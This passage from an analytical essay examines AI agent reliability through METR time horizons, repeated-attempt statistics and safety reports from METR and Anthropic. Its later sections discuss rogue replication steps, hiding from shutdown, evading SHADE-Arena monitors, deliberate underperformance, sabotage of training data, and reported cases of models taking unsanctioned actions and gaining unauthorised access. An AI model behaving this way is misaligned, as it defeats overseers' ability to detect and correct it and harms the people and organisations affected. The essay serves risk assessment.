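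Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, replied that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, so hard tasks already lower the curve at that length. Moss agreed that "typical" was the wrong label for METR's figure, but doubted that it was marginal either. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon as an average over tasks of the same length, which supports Kwa's interpretation of what METR is trying to estimate.

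Estimates of the 80 percent horizon still differ. Barry built a similar model and also calculated marginal horizons, but Barry's 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's for Opus 4.5 was about an eighth as long. Barry suggested that the results differed because Moss included tasks whose lengths were only estimated, and Barry left them out.

Moss's marginal figures are probably much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and passed 94 percent of its attempts at tasks 16 to 66 minutes long. Opus 4.6 is the better model, but the improvement would have been very sudden if Opus 4.5's average success fell below 80 percent after only five minutes.

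The marginal horizon is the right one for planning a single piece of work if you know only how long the work would take. It is too pessimistic if you also know that the task is easier than most tasks of its length. The 80 percent figure is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR reports on its measurements page that GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed at about another third.

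### Why nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon

Kwa and colleagues concluded that they had too few tasks to measure horizons even at 95 percent success. In the note on limits, the METR author estimates that measuring the 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, while METR's whole suite has 228. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 unrelated tasks in a row, so a perfect score on fewer tasks would leave considerable doubt about whether an agent's success rate is above 99 percent.

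The tasks have to be varied because rare failures often have unusual causes. If 300 tasks all involve writing similar Python scripts, an agent could pass every one and still fail the first time it has to read a file in an unexpected format.

The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them have a broken scoring program or unfair instructions, a perfect agent passes only 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon is zero. Claude Opus 4.6 already passed 98 percent of its attempts at METR's 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and we can't tell from the total alone whether the other 2 percent failed because of the model's mistakes or faults in the tasks. METR adds that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on.

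Any 99 percent figure therefore depends mostly on the chosen curve. The uncorrected fits for Opus 4.6 in the table above, extended to 99 percent, give a horizon of about eight seconds on the Weibull curve, 19 seconds on METR's curve, and two minutes on METR's curve with the same slope for all models. None of these is a useful estimate of what the model can do reliably.

METR expects horizons at very high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50 and 80 percent. That holds on any of the three curves if the curve keeps its shape, but not if agents sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Barry's capped curve allows for such failures with a failure rate of at least one in 200 even on trivial tasks, which is similar to what some research finds for people. With such a cap, there is no 99.9 percent horizon, however long the 50 percent horizon becomes, unless the failure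 rate on trivial tasks falls.

### Measuring agents against people

People don't complete long tasks with 99 percent reliability either. METR's fitted curve for its human contractors gives a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about eight minutes, a ratio of 12. Extended to a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives a success rate of about 7 percent. Critics of fixed percentages argue that it makes little sense to call an AI less capable than people just because it completes fewer than half of such tasks. They propose measuring the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than people.

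This human-relative horizon is the point where the two success curves cross. If the agent has horizon h and slope β, and people have horizon H and slope B, METR's formula gives

crossing point = (h^β / H^B)^(1/(β − B))

GPT-5's slope is about 0.84, while people's is about 0.56. Their curves cross at about four and a half hours, roughly twice GPT-5's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 was more reliable than the contractors on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. By this measure, AI progress looks much faster, with a doubling time of 1.9 months instead of seven.

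The human-relative horizon becomes unstable when a model's slope is close to people's, because the formula divides by the difference between the two slopes. The first estimates gave Claude Opus 4.5 almost the same slope as people and a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If people had completed 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent on the fitted curve, its horizon would have been 36 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would have fallen from 440 minutes to 39, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's.

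The people in METR's data are also a poor standard, because the contractors could earn more by giving up on hard tasks and moving on. With better incentives, they would probably have completed more of the long tasks. Even if METR paid people to persist, it would have to extrapolate the human curve to tasks of several weeks, because it has timed nobody on tasks that long.

The comparison also leaves out how often the agent succeeds, which matters most for judging how dangerous it is. GPT-5 draws level with the contractors on tasks of four and a half hours, where both succeed only about 36 percent of the time.

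## Does trying again help?

A 50 percent success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance of succeeding at every task, or that it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half. In the first case, an agent that gets ten attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once. In the second, nine more attempts don't help. METR's curves don't show which case applies, because they give only the average success rate at each task length. Finding out requires having the same agent attempt the same task several times.

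### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k matters to a mathematician who wants one correct proof, since a proof checker can reject the failures, while pass^k matters to a bank whose agent makes the same kind of transfer every day.

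Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p in each attempt, whatever happens in the others. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass^k = p^k. For an agent that succeeds half the time, ten attempts give a pass@k of 99.9 percent and a pass^k of 0.1 percent. A high pass@k is useful only if someone or something can tell which attempt succeeded. The formula also assumes that a failure doesn't make the next attempt harder, for example by alerting somebody.

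Both formulas describe a single task, so for a collection of tasks they should be applied to each task and the results averaged. Applying them to the average success rate instead makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low whenever some tasks are harder than others. Khanal and colleagues cite an example from τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents that introduced pass^k. GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks in one attempt and 25 percent in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, it would have completed only 2 percent of them eight times in a row. It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and weak on others.

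Researchers estimate these measures by counting subsets of the observed attempts. If an agent succeeds in three of eight attempts, there are 28 possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeed in three of the pairs, so pass^2 is about 11 percent, and at least one succeeds in 18, so pass@2 is about 64 percent. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, points out that such figures predict new attempts only if the attempts are independent for a given task and the setup stays the same.

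If every attempt fails, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this doesn't prove the agent can never succeed. METR usually makes six to eight attempts at a task. An agent with a 2 percent chance of success would fail all eight 85 percent of the time, but in a hundred attempts it would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time. METR's data therefore can't distinguish impossible tasks from tasks that an agent would complete if it tried often enough.

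### How often attempts agree

METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50 percent chance of success, then on average GPT-5 would complete 50 percent of the tasks with one attempt, 58 percent with up to two and 67 percent with up to ten. If every task had a 50 percent chance per attempt, it would complete 99.9 percent of them with up to ten.

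Across all of METR's models, repeated attempts at the same task agreed in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent that Nguyen and Fithian would expect from task length alone. Even 60 percent is high, because most tasks in the suite are either very easy or very hard for any given model. The gap doesn't mean that one attempt influences another. Zhao tested for one possible influence, a fault shared by attempts that started at about the same time. These attempts showed no sign of agreeing more often than attempts that started further apart, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

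The agreement also shows in Merlet Echavarría's finding that the horizon for four successes in a row is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If the agent either always succeeded or always failed at any given task, the two horizons would be the same. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the agent would need an 84 percent success rate on each attempt to have a 50 percent chance of four successes in a row. METR's curve, with a slope of 0.8, reaches that rate only at tasks eight times shorter. The measured ratio is closer to the first case.

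Other tests of agents show that retrying helps less than the formula predicts. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed three attempts by each of 22 models at each of 108 tasks that take about 20 turns of using software tools such as calendars and databases. The models succeeded on all three attempts in 12.5 percent of model-task pairs, failed on all three in 65 percent, and had mixed results in 22.5 percent. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the model Qwen3.8-Max attempted about 3,000 command-line tasks three times each. It never solved any task in 20 of the 46 task families.

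In *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to repair each of 29 computer games three times. It repaired 11 on the first attempt and 17 within two attempts, but the third attempt added only one more. It repaired ten of the games on all three attempts. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a small model controlled a simulated robot in 720 scenes, with 16 attempts at each. Each doubling of the attempts raised the success rate by only three or four percentage points.

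| Test | Attempts | Success with one attempt | At least one success | Prediction if all attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools, 22 models | 3 | 24% | 35% | 55% |
| Command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| Game repairs, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 38% | 62% | 76% |
| Simulated robot | 16 | 64% | 77% | almost 100% |

Pooling strong and weak models somewhat exaggerates the gap in the first row. In the second row, 16 percent is the average of all three attempts. The first attempt succeeded 22.8 percent of the time and the later ones only about 12 percent, so conditions may have changed between them. GPT-6 Astra gained the most from retrying, but 29 tasks are too few to say whether newer models generally benefit more.

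Agents can also succeed at a long task on some attempts and fail on others. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model completed it in six of ten, and also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. If a model has a 30 percent success rate, someone who tests it only once has a 70 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it can't carry out the attack, but there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. On other long tasks, repeated attempts have so far all failed. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR describes two programming projects that would take a person more than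 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, although a model with a 30 percent success rate on a task would still fail five attempts in a row 17 percent of the time.

It is unclear whether repeated attempts at the same task give more mixed results as tasks get longer. Khanal and colleagues conclude that strong models are more variable on long tasks than on short ones, because the variance in the models' success rates was about two and a half times as high on long tasks. But they measured variance between tasks, not between attempts at the same task. That variance would also rise if a model always succeeded at some long tasks and always failed at others.

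### When each attempt rarely succeeds

The difference between coin tosses and fixed outcomes is larger when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds 1 percent of the time, averaged across plans, and tries the same plan a hundred times. If every plan has a 1 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If one plan in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the probability is still 1 percent. If one plan in ten works 10 percent of the time and the rest never do, it is about 10 percent.

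The correlation between two attempts at the same task measures where an agent falls between these extremes. It is

ρ = (pass^2 − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the average success rate and pass^2 is also an average over tasks. If ρ is 0, every task has the same chance of success. If ρ is 1, attempts at the same task always agree. To turn ρ into a forecast, one also has to assume how the chance of success varies between tasks. A common choice is the beta distribution, which Nguyen and Fithian use for a similar purpose. With φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that all k attempts fail is then the product of

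((1 − p)φ + i) / (φ + i)

for i from 0 to k − 1.

| Correlation between attempts | Ten attempts, 50% average success | A hundred attempts, 1% average success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters for the agent that succeeds half the time, but it cuts the other agent's chance by two thirds. The correlations in the tests above are much higher, at about 0.4 for the command-line tasks, 0.6 for the software tools and 0.8 for the robot. GPT-5's split into thirds implies a correlation of 0.67. With correlations this high, a hundred attempts would raise the chance of success from 1 percent to only about 5 percent. But the agents in all these tests succeed far more than 1 percent of the time, and the correlation may be different for tasks that agents almost always fail.

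The calculation also assumes that the agent repeats one plan. Trying different plans can help a lot even when repeating the same one doesn't. If one plan in a hundred works, and the agent picks a new plan at random each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts is again 63 percent.

### Making attempts different

Attempts at the same task differ even when nobody tries to vary them, because a language model picks each word partly at random. Lee compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Both used much the same tools in the first half. Later, the failed attempts moved away from the tools that most successful attempts used, and one unusual choice made the next 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of attempts that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success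 rate by 8.8 percentage points. Straying could also be a result of failure, since an agent whose attempt is already failing has reason to try other tools.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run*, are more sceptical that anyone can pick out the attempts worth restarting. They trained programs to predict whether an agent would fail to fix a software problem from the record of its attempt. The predictions contained no measurable information beyond how hard the problem was and how good the model was. An earlier system that restarted attempts based on such predictions raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

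Restarts could still help a lot, because the same model's results can vary considerably between attempts at the same problem. Two older Llama models attempted each of 522 software problems at least four times. Shi and Assunção attribute 53 percent of the variation in results to the difficulty of the problem and 42 percent to differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem. Only 4.6 percent came from one model being better suited than the other to a particular problem.

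This last figure suggests that switching to another model adds little beyond the extra attempt. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with model A, which solves any problem 70 percent of the time, and model B, which solves any problem 60 percent of the time. Trying each once succeeds 88 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for trying A twice. The comparison depends on A's attempts being independent. If A always fails at the same 30 percent of problems, a second attempt by A adds nothing and B is the better choice.

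Data on seven newer models don't settle which case is closer to the truth. The best model solved 76.8 percent of 500 problems, and 86.8 percent were solved by at least one of the seven. Passing each of the best model's failures to a second model would have raised the total by about seven percentage points. But each model attempted each problem only once, so nobody knows how much a second attempt by the best model would have helped. All seven failed on the same 64 problems, which accounted for 45 percent of all failures.

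METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a larger estimate of what several models can do together. METR calculated a time horizon for an imaginary agent that matches the best real agent on each task. This time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warns that the estimate is biased upwards, because it credits the luckiest agent on each task and may include reward hacks. Luck should still count for someone who can make many attempts and keep the one that works, but reward hacks should be excluded.

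Changing the target can help more than changing the model. An agent that can't get into one well-protected server will probably fail again tomorrow, but another server may lack the protection that stopped it. Changing tools can also help. If an agent keeps failing because it misreads screenshots, it can avoid the problem by using a command line that does the same job. The gain depends on whether the new target or tool differs in what made the agent fail, so trying a thousand servers with the same software and settings may be no better than trying one.

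An agent can also learn from its failures. If its chance of success stays at 1 percent, it has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If its chance starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point after each failure, that figure is 90 percent. However, a model usually starts each attempt with no memory of the last one, so it or its software has to record what went wrong and use that record in later attempts.

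Stored lessons often don't prevent similar failures later. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent worked through 500 tasks and recorded lessons from its mistakes. It failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure. A program judged the resemblance by comparing descriptions of the errors. Many descriptions will sound alike in a narrow subject, so the true rate of repeated mistakes may be lower. Each task was also new, and an agent that retries the same task has a better chance of using what it learned.

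### Shared blind spots

Running many copies of one model makes it easy to try many times, but the copies have the same knowledge and the same gaps. If they all misunderstand a security system, they will all fail against it. Princeton HAL, a project that tests AI agents, found that agents also choose similar kinds of actions from one attempt to the next, although they vary the order.

In *Memphis* (2026), the model Sol managed a simulated project with hired workers and made the same mistakes in the same scenarios in all three rounds of testing. In one scenario it stopped looking for lights each time, and in another it improvised unsuitable stands. Improvised stands had also caused 14 of its 16 trials to fail in an earlier simulator with different code and different workers, so the mistake probably came from the model rather than the simulation.

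Related agents share some of these faults. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected failures from 22 combinations of a model and its surrounding software, and sorted the failures by specific cause. Four of nine pairs of related combinations shared at least one cause, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. Nine pairs is a small sample, but the difference is in the expected direction.

Using models from different companies reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This was more common among related models and among more accurate ones, even when the accurate models had different architectures or makers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose identical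 wrong answers more often than by chance, so a group of models is less varied than its number of providers suggests. These findings come from questions with short answers. On a long task, two agents can make the same mistake but get different results if only one notices it in time.

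## Must a misaligned agent be highly reliable to be dangerous?

To run without human permission, an agent has to get money or stolen credentials, get computing power, install a working copy of itself, keep that copy running, and stay hidden from people who would shut it down. Some safety evaluators argue that only a highly reliable agent could manage this, because everything has to go right for weeks or months while banks, hosting companies and the police respond to what it does. An agent that is fairly good at every part will probably fail at one of them.

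### Many necessary parts

Suppose the agent succeeds at each of these five parts 80 percent of the time, whatever happens in the others. It then completes the whole plan 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of the time. To complete it 80 percent of the time, the agent would have to succeed at each part about 96 percent of the time. If the plan has more parts, each one has to be more reliable still:

| Success at each part | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
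|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Staying hidden is also a task with no natural end. An agent with a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed in any given week has only a 7 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year. To have an 80 percent chance over the year, it would need a 99.6 percent chance each week.

The 33 percent figure assumes that the parts are independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the whole plan would succeed 80 percent of the time. If the agent instead had two independent tries at each part except staying hidden, the plan would succeed 68 percent of the time, and most of the remaining failures would come from exposure.

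These figures fall further when people try to stop the agent. Nobody does that in METR's tasks, but a fraud team that spots one fake account can look for others like it, so a mistake in one part can make later parts harder.

Even a 33 percent chance of catastrophe would be alarming. The argument is reassuring only if the agent is much less reliable than in this example or the plan has many more parts, so evaluators need evidence about both.

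### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether six more months of development at OpenAI could produce a dangerous model. It considered rogue replication and AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, either of which could lead to an AI takeover.

METR first projected how far the time horizon could grow. It resampled its data many times to get ranges of plausible growth rates and plausible horizons for the current model, with a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for the current horizon. It moved the starting point back by 60 days because OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally before the release. As the worst case, METR used the value that only 2.5 percent of projections exceeded, which was a 50 percent horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other ways of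 extrapolating the trend would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for either danger.

An agent at that level would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR expected the agent's 80 percent horizon to be about a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. Rogue replication would require "significant robustness and reliability" at much more complex operations, while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams try to catch the agent.

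The 20-hour figure is a judgement based on experience with earlier models, and METR did not calculate it from the parts of a plan. The success curves from earlier sections give some idea of what it would mean for a plan that would take a person a working month of 167 hours:

| 50 percent horizon | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | almost 0% | 0.03% | 4% |
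| 13 h 25 min (METR's worst case) | 0.02% | 4% | 12% |
| 20 h | 0.3% | 8% | 15% |
| 40 h | 6% | 20% | 24% |

On the two flatter curves, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would complete a month-long plan about once in seven to twelve attempts. If the plan is about as hard as METR's tasks, that is too often to rule out danger. METR's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that real plans are harder than test tasks of the same length.

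METR had some evidence for this. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems in its tests but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI tools raised productivity little or not at all, even though the best agents already had horizons of about an hour. If an agent's real-world horizon were a tenth of its measured horizon, the 15 percent in the table would fall to 3 percent, and the 8 percent to almost nothing. The gap between tests and real work therefore strengthens the case that a dangerous agent would have to be very reliable on tests.

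METR warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, such as that OpenAI had given it any internal tools known to greatly improve the model's performance.

### Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic (2025) had used a similar argument in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. The report assessed sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, based partly on three claims:

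- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

For the first claim, Anthropic cited clear errors on long tasks even in small software projects, the kind of work where it had tried hardest to get good performance. Opus 4 also sometimes got two- or three-digit sums wrong and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up, errors that would make it hard for a model to pay for its own servers.

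The second claim concerns avoiding detection, the part of a plan that allows the fewest second tries. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and has to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. When Claude Opus 4 could reason in writing first, it always mentioned the side task in its reasoning, which made it easier to catch than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic was not very confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability on this test, and thought better instructions might noticeably improve the results.

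The third claim adds another requirement, that the agent have the same goal each time it resumes work. An agent working for weeks would have to resume many times. If it had a 95 percent chance of returning to the harmful plan each time, it would have only a 36 percent chance of continuing the plan through 20 sessions, even if it made no mistakes.

METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low and that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks. But METR found it plausible that very expensive software around the model, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 samples, could make the model reliable at many programming tasks of an hour or more. METR didn't consider this strong evidence of danger, because such software would be costly and impractical and sabotage would probably require far more than reliable hour-long work.

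Voting on every step would be particularly difficult for a rogue agent, because it would have to buy or steal all its computing power without attracting attention. If it took 1,000 samples per step, it would need roughly 1,000 times as much computing power. However, it would need much less if it voted only on a few critical decisions.

METR and Anthropic both considered whether a model might be pretending to be unreliable. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, because it had trained Opus 4 hard for reliability and the model's mistakes fitted a trend of gradual improvement from earlier models. Anthropic also argued that pretending would be counterproductive, since an unreliable model gets less work and less access. METR disagreed with this point, because a misaligned model might gain by hiding its abilities while it waits for a better opportunity. METR added that training for reliability on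 short tasks wouldn't necessarily make it hard for a model to fail long ones on purpose.

METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's written reasoning and found no sign of deliberate failure, though it called this evidence weak. It also argued that the model was too unreliable to mislead its testers in a sophisticated way. METR based this argument largely on the track record of earlier models. The argument would be circular if the only evidence of unreliability came from the same tests.

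### How the argument has aged

METR's projection for OpenAI seems to have held. GPT-5.2 had a 50 percent horizon of about 5.9 hours, less than half the projected worst case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came closer in February 2026, with about 12 hours, but its 80 percent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. METR had assumed a fourfold gap, which would put the worst case's 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 20 minutes.

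Agents soon passed the 20-hour level. Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours requires 2.9 doublings, which would take 20 months at the old pace of one every seven months, but eight and a half months at the pace in METR's January figures. By November 2026, recent models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a work week. In its June progress report, METR had already described agents that could do some tasks that would take people weeks. These tasks come from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent recreates a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

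METR had said only that a time horizon below 20 hours was too low for rogue replication, so passing that level doesn't show that agents are capable of it. But evaluators can no longer rule it out based on a short time horizon alone, and now have to show that agents fall short in some other way.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an outside summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small deployments without permission but couldn't make them highly robust. If so, an agent needs high reliability to keep a rogue deployment going but much less to start one.

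Anthropic's argument has changed as well. Its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 still cited the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and limited ability in long software tasks. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk was very low, though its confidence came partly from several weeks of public use without a major incident. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins with the narrower claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim could hold even as time horizons grow, because a model could be very good at long tasks and still be bad at doing them secretly. But the report lists as a limitation that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for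 misalignment from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check most of the underlying evidence.

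In 2025, limited capability was one of several reasons to consider the risk low. In the October review it was the main reason, although measured horizons had grown more than tenfold in the meantime. If monitoring and training provide little protection, the low rating depends on agents remaining incapable.

That protection could disappear quickly. In the example with five parts at 80 percent each, suppose developers halve the agent's hazard rate in every part. Its success rate rises to 89 percent on each part and from 33 to 57 percent on the whole plan. A second halving raises the success rate on the whole plan to 76 percent. If the hazard rate halves as often as time horizons double, the two halvings take about seven months in total at the pace reported in November 2026.

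METR has also become less sure about automated research, the other danger it considered in 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

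In its review of the pilot report, METR asked developers to find ways to set an upper bound on the capabilities of models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours. METR's own suite could not do this in May 2026, because its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours.

### Do agents fail in a consistent direction?

A long misaligned plan requires an agent to keep pursuing the same wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of AI models look like this or like random mistakes. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

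error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, such as by picking the same wrong answer, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

If an agent's code passes a test in a programming task with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). The incoherence, or the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore p. Variance makes up 70 percent of the error if the code passes 70 percent of the time, and the error is all bias if the code never passes.

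Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions covered science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and the models' attitudes to things such as being switched off. When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, incoherence rose with length in every setting. On the longest problems, most of the error came from variance.

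Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. An agent may take longer because it is confused, so this doesn't prove that length causes incoherence. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long attempts are partly a result of confusion.

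Larger models weren't always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

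Averaging several answers reduces the variance. In an experiment with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging groups of up to 32 answers divided the variance by the size of the group and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world usually can't average over several attempts, because it can't reset the world to its earlier state and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This fits the argument that a misaligned agent would have trouble carrying out a long plan. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

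But their measure cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, because a model that never solves a problem has a consistent error in either case. For example, GPT-5 always passes a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails another third. If it passes half of its attempts at the rest, variance accounts for a sixth of its error and bias for the other five sixths. That much bias does not show that GPT-5 was pursuing a wrong goal on the tasks it always failed.

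The experiments also provide little evidence about a model that has already learned a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed training had rewarded roughly what the developers intended. Where training rewards something else, they worry that bias will come to dominate, because more capable models would pursue the wrong goal more consistently. The tested models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

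The finding is less reassuring if an agent can start again. Inconsistency makes a single long attempt more likely to go wrong, but at the same average success rate it also makes repeated attempts less alike, which makes it more likely that one of them will succeed.

### Harms that take only a short act

A harmful act that takes ten minutes has few necessary parts. On the three curves used above, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed at a task of that length 88 to 96 percent of the time, although METR judged the model far too unreliable for rogue replication.

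Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its pilot report. The report's evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that require long, reliable and hidden work, but less so about harms that could result from a single action. Anthropic was least able to rule out the danger that Opus 4 might deliberately leak company secrets, which could take very few steps. It also considered this danger the furthest removed from a direct catastrophe.

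Agents have since caused some real harm without being very reliable. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In those four, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so the cases are poor evidence that the models had harmful goals. But the incidents do show that an agent can do damage before it has completed, or even begun, a long plan.

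A short act could also contribute to a catastrophe if other people or later models do the rest. Anthropic's pilot report considers a model that hides a weakness in software for a future misaligned model to use, and one that tampers with the data used to train its successors. Either model would have to act unnoticed, but it wouldn't have to run its own servers for months. METR left most sabotage of this kind out of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but noted that such sabotage could make a later takeover harder to prevent.

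The number of steps such sabotage requires depends on the developer's precautions, such as who reviews the code and who can change the training data. In its review, METR objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of tampering with training data or sabotaging safety research. METR wrote that the models of 2025 could conceivably have been capable of sabotage if a developer took no precautions.

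## Can rare successes be enough?

An agent that completes a harmful plan in 1 percent of its attempts would fail almost any test of reliability, but it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. This is the main argument against the view that a misaligned agent has to be highly reliable to be dangerous. Defenders have to stop every attempt because one success is enough for the agent, and software is easy to copy and run in large numbers.

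The number of attempts the agent needs depends heavily on the success curve. For a task ten times as long as its 50 percent horizon, an agent would need about 5 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once on METR's curve, 11 on the Weibull curve, and 710 with a constant hazard rate.

The argument works only if four things are true:

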